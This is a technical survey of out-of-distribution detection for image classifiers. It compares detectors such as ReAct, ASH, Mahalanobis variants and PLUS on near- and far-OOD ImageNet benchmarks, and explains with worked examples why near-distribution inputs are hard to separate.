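| Detector | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.67 | 76.02 | 51.47 | 85.23 |
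| Energy score | 68.56 | 75.89 | 38.40 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 66.75 | 77.38 | 26.31 | 93.67 |
| ASH-S | 62.03 | 79.63 | 16.86 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 59.76 | 81.36 | 16.53 | 96.53 |

*ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, in percent, from Xu and colleagues.*

On near-OOD images, ReAct improves on the energy score by less than two points on either measure. SCALE does better but still accepts about 60% of them as in-distribution. An image that shares most of its features with a training class has activations with neither a low mean nor an uneven spread. The four methods also depend heavily on the type of network, and they often fail on transformers.

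### Capping large averages and rewarding large peaks

ReAct caps large averages of an activation map because it treats them as misleading, while NAP and DAVIS treat a high peak within the map as a sign of familiarity. These approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a map can have a high peak and a low average. On a 7 × 7 map, an activation of 9 at one position and zeros elsewhere gives an average of only 0.18, well below ReAct's cap of 1. The activation of 9 would have to cover six of the 49 positions before the cap had any effect. A uniform activation of 3.6 has a much lower peak, but its average is also 3.6, so the cap removes most of it.

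Large averages would then tend to come from broad responses, and large peaks from small, distinct patterns. If OOD images caused mainly broad responses and ID images mainly local ones, capping the averages and giving higher scores to large peaks would both help tell the two apart.

Results on textures make this explanation uncertain. A texture fills the whole image, so it should cause broad responses and benefit most from capping. Textures benefited least of the four sets with the standard ResNet-50, where the FPR95 fell only from 53.72% to 47.30%, but most with the weight-normalised network, where it fell from 61.65% to 13.74%. A familiar object in close-up would also cause broad responses, and the cap would reduce those too. To settle the question, researchers would have to check whether the activation maps behind the features that ReAct caps show broad or local responses in ID and OOD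 images.

### What a detector of absence misses

A detector that responds only to missing familiar features will pass any image that has all of them, whatever else the image contains. Suppose the ID image in the five-feature example shows a dog, and another photograph shows the same dog beside an animal the network has never seen. If no unit responds to the unknown animal, the features stay at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the logit stays at 6. Dietterich and Guyer say detection will fail on such images because the familiar object alone is enough to produce a high maximum logit.

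The opposite mistake happens when something hides a familiar object. If a fence covers most of the dog and only the first two features remain, the logit falls to 2, below the 2.8 that the OOD image gets after capping. No threshold could then accept the dog and reject the OOD image. The results with blurred objects are consistent with this, although a blur over the whole object is more extreme than most real obstructions.

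Dietterich and Guyer also expect deliberate attacks to be easy, though they did not test this. To hide a novel image from the detector, an attacker would need to change its pixels only slightly, raising the logit of just one class.

### Remedies and a later reply

Dietterich and Guyer propose several remedies but tested only one, training on extra labelled classes. For images with several objects, they suggest running an object detector first and scoring each object separately. This would help with the dog and the unknown animal only if the detector finds the animal, and a detector trained on known classes may overlook it.

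A more ambitious proposal is to learn what interesting image content looks like, whatever its class. If such a system found a region that seemed to contain an object but activated few learned features, the region would probably contain something new. Dietterich and Guyer are sceptical of ensembles that only measure uncertainty over the same features, and recommend that the members learn different features.

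They suspect that detecting absence is an inherent result of learning features from data without the novel classes. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, accept that most existing methods work this way but try to add a direct measure of novelty. They use a B-cos network, whose entire computation for a given input $x$ reduces to a single linear transformation. The weights of that transformation, $\theta(x)$, align with the parts of the input that the network uses. Their novelty score is high when the weights and the input point in different directions:

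$$G(x)=1-\cos\angle\big(\theta(x),x\big)$$

A large value means that much of the input did not contribute to the network's output. The final deviation score adds this value to a conventional measure, the distance between the image's features and those of the two nearest training examples. To detect differences in meaning, Sivaprasad and Fritz apply the same formula to a later layer instead of the pixels.

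In anomaly detection tests where a single class counted as normal, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 95.3% over eight datasets, compared with 93.8% for the best earlier method. When the normal class came from CIFAR-10 and the anomalies from the most similar CIFAR-100 class, the AUROC rose from 89.4% to 91.1%. On some benchmarks the combined score missed up to 40% fewer anomalies.

These comparisons are between complete systems with different networks, so they do not isolate the effect of the novelty score. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufacturing defects, the combined score reached 89.3%, while PatchCore, which compares small image patches with stored normal ones, reached 99.1%. The approach also needs a B-cos network and fine-tuning for each normal class, so it cannot simply be added to an existing classifier as ReAct or SCALE can.

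## Why near-distribution inputs are hard to separate

Detectors have improved much more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. Shin and Kim ran 18 detectors on the same ImageNet networks and test images. With ResNet-50, replacing the MSP with ASH raised the far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 95.74%, but the near-OOD AUROC only from 76.02% to 78.17%.

The table below includes some detectors that earlier sections did not describe. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which ID features vary. Relative Mahalanobis takes an image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the overall ID average. The versions marked "++" first scale all feature vectors to the same length.

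| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 73.52 | 86.04 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 53.21 | 51.56 |
| KNN | 68.56 | 90.30 | 73.93 | 90.71 |
| ViM | 72.04 | 92.61 | 77.03 | 92.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.10 | 79.03 | 92.65 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.71 | 95.13 | 79.87 | 93.29 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.71 | 86.17 | 79.99 | 92.61 |
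| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 75.75 | 85.22 | 80.07 | 92.64 |

*AUROC in percent for networks trained on ImageNet, from Shin and Kim.*

The best near-OOD AUROC on either network is about 80%. On a third network, Swin-T, the best AUROC is 79.70% for near-OOD images and 93.67% for far-OOD images. A method that does better on far-OOD images can do worse on near-OOD ones. With ResNet-50, KNN scores five points higher than the MSP on far-OOD images but seven points lower on near-OOD images.

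Part of the gap comes from mislabelled test images. The near-OOD figures average SSB-hard and NINCO, and an estimated 41.6% of SSB-hard's images are really ID. ASH has an AUROC of 72.89% on SSB-hard. If the mislabelled images score like other ID images, its AUROC on the rest would be about 89%. The true figure is probably lower, because an ID object in the background should raise the score less than one in the foreground.

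The gap is still large on NINCO, the cleaner test. With ResNet-50, ASH classifies 53% of NINCO images as ID, compared with 20% of far-OOD images. With ViT-B/16, even the best of the 18 detectors on NINCO classifies 47% of its images as ID.

There are four main explanations for why near-distribution inputs are hard to separate, and each calls for a different remedy. The inputs may activate familiar features, the network may lack the features that would distinguish them from in-distribution inputs, the detector may be unable to find those features even if the network has them, or the two distributions may overlap.

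### Familiar features in unfamiliar classes

Each class has some features that its training images activate strongly. Shin and Kim argue that far-OOD images largely fail to activate the features of their predicted class, while near-OOD images activate them about as strongly as ID images do. Scores based on confidence, overall activation or distance then give near-OOD and ID images similar values. This is the familiarity hypothesis applied to images that have nearly all the familiar features.

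Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Sparsity as a Key*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the final features of ViT-B/16. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a feature vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For each ImageNet class, they took the 5% of dictionary features with the highest average activation as its core features. Different classes shared almost no core features, except when the classes were related, such as breeds of cat.

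Images of plants from iNaturalist that the classifier had labelled as plant pots clearly activated the core features of the plant pot class, but barely activated those of the rose hip class. Across all classes, OOD images activated the core features of their predicted class more than those of other classes, but less than ID images did. OOD images also spread their activation more evenly over the core features, whereas ID images concentrated it on a few.

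These results come from iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, both far-OOD sets, and show that even far-OOD images partly activate the features of the predicted class. It is reasonable to expect images from a more similar class to activate those features more, and the core features shared by cat breeds support this, but it is an extrapolation.

Near-OOD images activate a network much as ID images do, but not identically. If the activations were identical, no score could separate the two groups. But when Shin and Kim added a score based on the features of the predicted class, near-OOD AUROC rose for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tested. Shared features therefore explain why common scores do badly, but they do not limit what a better score could achieve.

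### Features that training does not reward

A classifier is trained only to separate its training classes from each other, so it may give inputs from an unseen class the same features as inputs from a training class. No score computed from those features could then separate the two.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate this with a ResNet-18 trained only on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classifies with 95% accuracy. Fur alone might be enough to distinguish the cats from the other two classes, and dogs have fur too. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the points for dogs almost entirely covered those for cats.

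The features may still contain information about dogs. The plot shows only the two directions with the most variation, and the Mahalanobis distance can miss a difference in the features. Training on three very different classes is also an extreme case. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so a network trained on it has to learn much finer distinctions.

If missing features are the problem, training on more classes should help, as it did in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment. Li and colleagues found a related effect when they tested 54 pretrained networks on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet-1K. Networks first trained on ImageNet-21K did much better than others with nearly the same classification accuracy. But they had already seen these classes, so their results are little evidence of how well networks detect classes that are new to them.

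Networks can retain information that their training task does not need, so a feature may be present even if training did not reward it. How much they retain has to be measured.

### One relevant direction among thousands

Even if the features of ID and near-OOD images differ, a detector trained only on ID images has no examples showing which directions in feature space separate the two. Some directions reflect lighting, background or pose, and variation in those directions can hide the difference between ID and near-OOD images.

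A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ID features follow independent standard normal distributions in $d$ directions, and OOD images shift by $\delta$ in just one. A detector that knows the direction and the sign of the shift has an AUROC of $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all $d$ values. Its mean is $d$ for ID images and $d+\delta^2$ for OOD images, and its variances are $2d$ and $2d+4\delta^2$. For large $d$, its AUROC is therefore about

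$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d+4\delta^2}}\right)$$

| What the detector uses, for a shift of 2 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The relevant direction, with known sign | 92% |
| The relevant direction, with unknown sign | 86% |
| 32 directions, including the relevant one | 63% |
| 256 directions | 55% |
| All 2,048 directions | 52% |

Not knowing the right direction makes an otherwise easy-to-detect shift almost undetectable. The loss in detection performance should be smaller in practice, because real features are correlated and OOD images usually differ in more than one direction.

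Measuring distance in units of the data's spread can make this worse, because it enlarges differences in directions where ID features hardly vary. Li and colleagues modelled the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class with a normal distribution, then gradually moved the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which gives Euclidean distance. The model's fit to the ID features steadily worsened, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites this as independent support for its results on whitening.

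There is some evidence that ID data can help identify the relevant directions. In Shin and Kim's tests with ResNet-50, Relative Mahalanobis, which uses only ID data, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 76.71%, compared with 55.44% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but with ViT-B/16 the improvement was less than one point. Li and colleagues also found that it helped ResNets but gave vision transformers little or no benefit.

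In *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that near-OOD features spread into the directions where ID features vary least. If so, a detector could find those directions from ID data alone. Their method perturbs features in those directions and measures how far the features move. On a collection of skin disease photographs, they report an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%.

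This is weak evidence. They report an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04% without the perturbation. These cannot both be right, since an FPR95 of 42% limits the AUROC to about 97.9%. Their ImageNet tests use scenes, plants and textures, none of which is a standard near-OOD set. ViM already uses directions outside the main ID variation. Its near-OOD AUROC is four points below the MSP's with ResNet-50, but it beats the MSP with ViT-B/16, so those directions may be useful on some networks.

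### Measuring both losses with an oracle

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much error comes from missing features and how much from irrelevant ones. They tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the smaller ViT-S/16, and two ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers. All four networks had learned from ImageNet-1K, and the OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD.

For each pairing, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the penultimate features of both ID and OOD images, and tested it on held-out images from the same two sets. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's AUROC, $A_O$, as the best that any detector using these features could achieve. They call the gap between $A_O$ and 100% the irreducible error.

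They then compared the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with a version that had help from the OOD images. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. If $A_M$ is the AUROC of the ordinary distance and $A_P$ that of the assisted version, the total error splits into three parts:

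$$1-A_M=\underbrace{(1-A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}+\underbrace{(A_P-A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_O-A_P)}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 75%, the assisted version 87% and the oracle 93%. Of the ordinary distance's 25 points of error, 7 come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant features and 6 from other causes.

Li and colleagues chart the split for each network and dataset instead of listing the values, but they describe the main results:

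- Removing irrelevant directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average.
- For the two vision transformers, it removed nearly all of the error that was not irreducible.
- On iNaturalist and Textures, irrelevant features caused a significant share of the error.
- On the more difficult OOD sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD images.

The useful directions also differed between OOD sets. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions found using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. A detector therefore cannot rely on directions learned from one OOD set to detect all others.

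Larger networks reduce both kinds of error but do not eliminate them. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve networks, the largest being ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale data using the DINOv2 method. ViT-G/14 still had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best existing detector also performed well below the oracle. Using OOD images to choose directions closed much of that gap.

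The word "irreducible" is too strong for a linear oracle. Suppose a feature is near −3 for one training class, near 3 for another and near 0 for OOD images. No linear boundary separates the OOD images from both classes, but the distance to the nearest class does. A linear classifier is much more flexible with thousands of features, so the estimate may still be close, but it is not an upper limit on the performance of all detectors. The oracle also uses only the penultimate features, and earlier layers may contain information that these have lost.

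The error could also be too low if the ID and OOD photographs differ in source or image processing, because the oracle can then use those differences to separate them without recognising new classes. This is less of a concern for ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same larger collection as the ID images.

The estimate for irrelevant features also has a weakness. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, which are not necessarily those that best separate ID from OOD images. Some of the 10-point gain may come simply from using fewer directions. The failure to transfer between OOD sets is better evidence that the choice of directions matters.

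### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that feature-based and logit-based detectors are misspecified, meaning that they would give wrong answers even if their measurements were perfect. A feature-based detector measures how far an image lies from the training features, and a logit-based detector measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

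Some errors occur on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier should be uncertain which label applies. In tests by Li and colleagues, logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Other errors occur on unfamiliar images that the classifier labels confidently. A small network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labeled real trucks. With ImageNet networks, logit-based scores were close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures. Some of those images show zebras, which are ID, but probably too few to explain the poor result.

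| Backbone | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

*FPR95 in percent with ImageNet-1K as ID, from Li and colleagues; lower is better.*

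Averaged over 14 networks and three OOD sets, the MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images. This rate depends heavily on the setup. With ResNet-50 and iNaturalist, Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70.0% for the maximum logit, while Shin and Kim report 30.6%. The two studies probably used different checkpoints or selections of images.

Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. Adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis distance helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear benefit on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain the network's weights are, but this uncertainty shrinks as the amount of ID data increases, even if inputs from new classes stay just as common. In an experiment with three classes, a Bayesian final layer got worse at detecting OOD inputs as the training set grew.

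Training on OOD examples helps if they resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The classifier put bottles and cans into the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Such a class is therefore most likely to miss near-OOD inputs.

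In another test, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers. This improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

Their criticism also applies to models that estimate how common an input is in the ID data. The ideal detector would compare an input's probability under the OOD distribution with its probability under the ID distribution, but a model of the ID data gives only the ID probability. In their example, ID and OOD values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data has an AUROC of about 86%. A deliberately wrong model with its mean far below zero reaches 92%, because it assigns higher probability to lower values.

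But if the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 8%, while the perfect model's would still be 86%. The example shows that knowing something about the OOD data is valuable, but not that the ID distribution is a bad guide when nothing else is known.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* replies to Li and colleagues and treats the two studies as complementary. On different tests, it finds the same kind of gap between an oracle and detectors that have no OOD examples. It also reports that some failures come from faulty benchmarks, such as one whose OOD set includes a training class, and that a better protocol can remove these failures.

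The strongest criticism of current detectors is that they can't guarantee correct results. Distance and uncertainty measure unfamiliarity indirectly, and they will always be wrong for some inputs. How often they are wrong depends on the network and the data. An indirect measure can work quite well when the new classes are different enough, as with an FPR95 of 20% on far-OOD images.

### When the two distributions overlap

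If ID and OOD inputs can be identical, every detector must make mistakes. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what this implies for a detector that learns only from ID data. The paper calls detection learnable if, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given family, the same algorithm gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it, given enough ID data.

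Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the average errors of detector $h$ on ID and OOD inputs. Its overall error is

$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

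Here $\inf$ is the lowest error that any available detector can reach or approach. The condition requires that the same detector can reach or approach the lowest error on ID inputs and the lowest error on OOD inputs at once.

Suppose 20% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs come from a shared region where nothing distinguishes them. A detector that accepts everything makes no ID errors, and one that rejects everything makes no OOD errors, so the right side of the condition is zero. But a single detector must accept or reject the shared inputs. If half of all inputs are OOD, either choice gives an overall error of at least 10%, so the condition fails. If only 1% are OOD, accepting the shared inputs adds 0.2% to the overall error, while rejecting them adds 19.8%. The best choice therefore depends on the OOD fraction $\alpha$, which can't be learned from ID training data.

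AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. Two possible OOD distributions may overlap with different parts of the ID distribution and so require different rankings, and ID data does not show which will occur.

Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues show that no learning method succeeds with detectors of limited complexity if it must work for every pair of non-overlapping distributions and there are enough possible inputs. For standard fully connected networks, they find that detection is learnable across all such pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has no practical value.

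The results are more favourable for narrower families. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one detector can be nearly optimal on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues say this theory supports detection of far-OOD images, whose classes and style clearly differ from those of the ID images, but they conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

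*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Even then, detection is not always learnable when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. It is learnable if OOD inputs lie outside the region occupied by ID inputs and that region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two ID inputs is also in the region. Near-OOD inputs may well break this condition, since an unfamiliar breed could lie between two familiar ones.

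These theorems concern the worst case over a family of distributions. They rule out a universal guarantee, but a particular detector may still do well on a particular dataset. They also don't measure how much real images overlap. People checked every NINCO image and could tell that it showed no ImageNet object, so overlap between the images themselves cannot be the main reason the best detectors accept about half of them. The features may still overlap, because a network can give the same features to two images that a person easily tells apart.

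### Two similar terriers

Norfolk and Norwich terriers look much alike, but a Norfolk's ears fold forward and a Norwich's stand up. Suppose a classifier was trained on many breeds, including Norfolk terriers but not Norwich terriers. It labels a photograph of a Norwich terrier as a Norfolk, and the detector must then accept or reject the photograph.

The coat, muzzle and short legs activate the usual Norfolk features, so confidence is high and the overall activation looks normal. If the upright ears change the pattern of activation within those features, another score could detect the difference, but only by comparing the photograph with how Norfolk terriers specifically normally vary.

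The network may not represent the ears. If it can recognise every training breed from coat, colour and body shape, training does not require it to learn ear position, and both terriers could end up with the same features. A new score computed from those features could not then separate them. That would take a network with other features, for example one trained on more breeds, including some that differ mainly in their ears, though not necessarily Norwich terriers.

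Ear position may instead be one direction among 2,048. If the Norwich terriers are 2 standard deviations from the Norfolks in that direction, the simple model above gives an AUROC of 92% for a detector that monitors only that direction and 52% for one that monitors all 2,048. A few labelled photographs of Norwich terriers would reveal the direction, but they might not help detect another unfamiliar breed with a Norfolk's ears and a longer tail.

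Some photographs don't show whether a dog is a Norwich or a Norfolk terrier. The ears may be out of frame, or the dog may be a young Norwich puppy, whose ears are folded like a Norfolk's. No score, network or set of OOD examples can reliably separate the two breeds in these photographs. The system can reject them all, including some of Norfolks, accept them all, including some of Norwich terriers, or request another picture.

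Whether an input is OOD also depends on the choice of labels. If the training class were "terrier", a Norwich terrier would be ID and accepting it would be correct. Li and colleagues make a similar point about a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. A model that tracks how common each breed is would rate a typical dog as about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, even if the aim is only to flag images that show neither animal.

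A developer can use an oracle to help choose between the remedies. The oracle here is a linear classifier trained on the network's features for a few hundred photographs of each breed, then tested on new photographs. If it separates the breeds but the detector does not, the features contain the information needed and the score doesn't capture it. If the oracle fails on photographs that a person can tell apart, the developer should try a more flexible classifier or earlier layers before concluding that the network needs other features.

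## Scores built for near-distribution inputs

Without OOD examples, a detector has to be built on a guess about which directions in feature space will separate unfamiliar classes from familiar ones. PLUS uses the directions most active for the predicted class, ActSub sorts directions by their influence on the logits, and P-OCS uses the directions in which ID features vary least.

### PLUS: deviation within the predicted class

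Shin and Kim designed PLUS (per-class low-dimensional subspace signal) as an addition to existing detectors. It measures how far an input deviates in a few directions chosen for the predicted class and gives more weight to directions in which that class normally varies little.

The two terriers show why the weighting matters. Suppose one direction in feature space tracks coat colour and another tracks ear position, and Norfolk terriers average zero on both. Their colour varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 2, but their ears always fold, so the standard deviation for ear position is only 0.5.

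| Photograph | Colour | Ears | Plain distance | Whitened squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk with an unusual colour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Norwich with an average colour | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

By plain distance, the Norwich is more typical than the oddly coloured Norfolk. Whitening reverses this order by dividing each value by the class's standard deviation before squaring. If the values follow normal distributions, 95% of Norfolks have a whitened squared distance below 5.99. A threshold of 5.99 would accept the oddly coloured Norfolk and flag the Norwich.

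The ordinary Mahalanobis distance also whitens, but it usually applies one covariance matrix to all classes, so including breeds with variable ears would obscure how little a Norfolk's ears vary. With 2,048 features, each class's full covariance matrix would have about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training images per class. With 16 directions, each matrix has 136 distinct entries. Using few directions also leaves out much of the irrelevant variation that can hide a small shift.

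PLUS works as follows:

1. It scales each penultimate feature vector to length 1, which gives $x$.
2. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the training features. The autoencoder has 6,144 units but keeps only the 32 most active for each image, a design known as top-k. Each unit has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction when active.
3. For each class, it selects the 16 units with the highest average activation on that class's training images.
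4. It converts their decoder directions into 16 perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space. These form the matrix $Q_c$.
5. From at most 300 training images per class, it estimates the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features in those 16 directions. It adds 0.001 to each variance for stability.
6. For a new image with predicted class $\hat c$, it computes the whitened squared distance:

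$$z(x)=\left\lVert \Sigma_{\hat c}^{-1/2}\left(Q_{\hat c}^{\top}x-\mu_{\hat c}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

7. It standardises $z$ and an existing deviation score $s$ using their means $\nu$ and standard deviations $\tau$ on correctly classified validation images, then adds half of one to the other:

$$S(x)=\frac{s(x)-\nu_s}{\tau_s}+0.5\,\frac{z(x)-\nu_z}{\tau_z}$$

In the two-dimensional example, whitened squared distances have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the Norwich's squared distance of 9 standardises to 3.5 and the Norfolk's 2.25 to 0.125. If an existing detector gives both photographs a standardised score of 0.5, the combined scores are 2.25 for the Norwich and 0.56 for the Norfolk.

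The constant in step 5 limits how much whitening can magnify a small deviation. Because the features have length 1, their variances across all 512 to 2,048 directions sum to at most 1, so the average variance is at most about 0.002. Adding 0.001 therefore changes a typical direction's variance substantially, although the selected directions probably vary more than average.

PLUS also ignores any difference outside the 16 directions. If ear position isn't among them, the Norwich's $z$ looks ordinary.

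### Gains from adding PLUS

When Shin and Kim added $z$ to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks, near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The examples below include GEN, a detector based on the entropy of the class probabilities.

| Backbone | Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ASH | 78.17 → 81.34 | 63.33 → 61.32 | 95.74 → 95.61 |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis++ | 74.71 → 78.23 | 69.05 → 66.51 | 95.13 → 95.45 |
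| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis++ | 79.87 → 81.09 | 65.63 → 63.87 | 93.29 → 92.26 |
| Swin-T | ASH | 46.47 → 70.79 | 95.04 → 87.38 | 44.64 → 74.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B | GEN | 82.96 → 84.95 | 59.02 → 52.62 | 89.97 → 91.87 |
| ResNet-18 | MSP | 72.43 → 74.90 | 69.88 → 70.53 | 83.00 → 86.50 |

*Percentages before and after adding PLUS, from Shin and Kim.*

The largest gains are for detectors that had failed. ASH was worse than chance on Swin-T, so almost any useful signal would have helped. Comparing the best detector on each network before and after adding PLUS shows smaller gains in near-OOD AUROC, from 0.9 points on MaxViT-T (a hybrid of convolutions and attention) to 3.2 points on ResNet-50.

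FPR95 improved less consistently. It got slightly worse on near-OOD images in four of the 126 combinations, all with the MSP or a detector that measures distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.

The 18 detectors did not include SCALE, so it is unclear whether PLUS would improve it too. On near-OOD images with ResNet-50, SCALE alone does about as well as ASH with PLUS. All the PLUS figures come from the preprint's own experiments, not from an independent replication.

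Combining two detectors often helps even if neither targets near-OOD images, so Shin and Kim tested replacing $z$ with each of six strong existing detectors, using the same weight. On ResNet-50, adding $z$ raised near-OOD AUROC by 4.83 points on average, compared with 1.86 for adding an existing detector. Adding $z$ to a pair of existing detectors also helped in all 714 cases. But on MaxViT-T, adding $z$ helped more than adding Mahalanobis++ for only 9 of 17 detectors, so its advantage over a good conventional detector depends on the network.

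### Which parts of PLUS matter

To find the source of the gain, Shin and Kim changed the directions and the way $z$ accounts for spread. In every version, they added half of $z$ to Mahalanobis++.

| Directions | Spread | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ alone | – | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| 16 most active units | each class's own | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| 16 most active units | shared by all classes | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
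| 16 most active units | ignored (plain distance) | 80.33 | 75.46 | 80.04 |
| 16 random directions | each class's own | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| 16 random units | each class's own | 79.34 | 74.83 | 78.00 |
| PCA on each class | each class's own | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |
| All directions | each class's own, stabilised | 80.52 | 75.58 | 79.11 |

*Near-OOD AUROC in percent, from Shin and Kim.*

Random directions give essentially no gain, so the choice of directions matters. Using the class's own spread also matters, especially on ResNet-50, where replacing it with a shared spread removes almost all the improvement.

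The sparse autoencoder matters less. PCA on each class's features does slightly better than the autoencoder on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T and worse on ResNet-50. PCA leads on five of the seven networks, but the averages are almost identical (79.70% for PCA and 79.73% for the autoencoder). Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it is more consistent. It is at most 0.93 points behind the best choice of directions on any network, while PCA is up to 1.91 points behind.

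The PCA version succeeds using the directions in which a class varies *most*, so the directions useful to PLUS need not have low variance. They do have to be directions that the class uses, and the detector has to measure each deviation relative to the class's normal range in that direction.

The autoencoder may also help researchers see which units classes share, since all classes draw on the same dictionary. The 118 dog breeds in ImageNet share their most active units 2.7 to 8.9 times as much as random groups of classes do, depending on the network. PCA on each class gives each one its own directions, which don't correspond across classes in this way.

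Training the PLUS autoencoder on Swin-T features took 7 to 9 minutes on one graphics card, and computing $z$ adds at most 0.2% to a typical network's prediction time.

### Scoring the sparse features directly

Oh and colleagues built a detector on ViT-B/16 that uses a sparse autoencoder more directly. It compares the pattern of active dictionary features with the average pattern for the predicted class, which the paper calls a class activation profile. Two of the paper's three authors later wrote the PLUS paper.

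The autoencoder has 7,680 features and keeps 128 active for each image. For each class, the detector takes the 15% of features with the highest average activation. It divides the class averages by their sum to get proportions $Q_i$, does the same for the image to get $P_i$, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose three features normally make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a class's activation. A familiar image with 50%, 35% and 15% has a deviation score of 0.02, and an OOD image with 40%, 30% and 30% scores 0.17. An image whose features activate in the usual proportions but at half the usual strength scores zero. The score therefore doesn't capture the weaker activation of core features that Oh and colleagues observed in OOD images.

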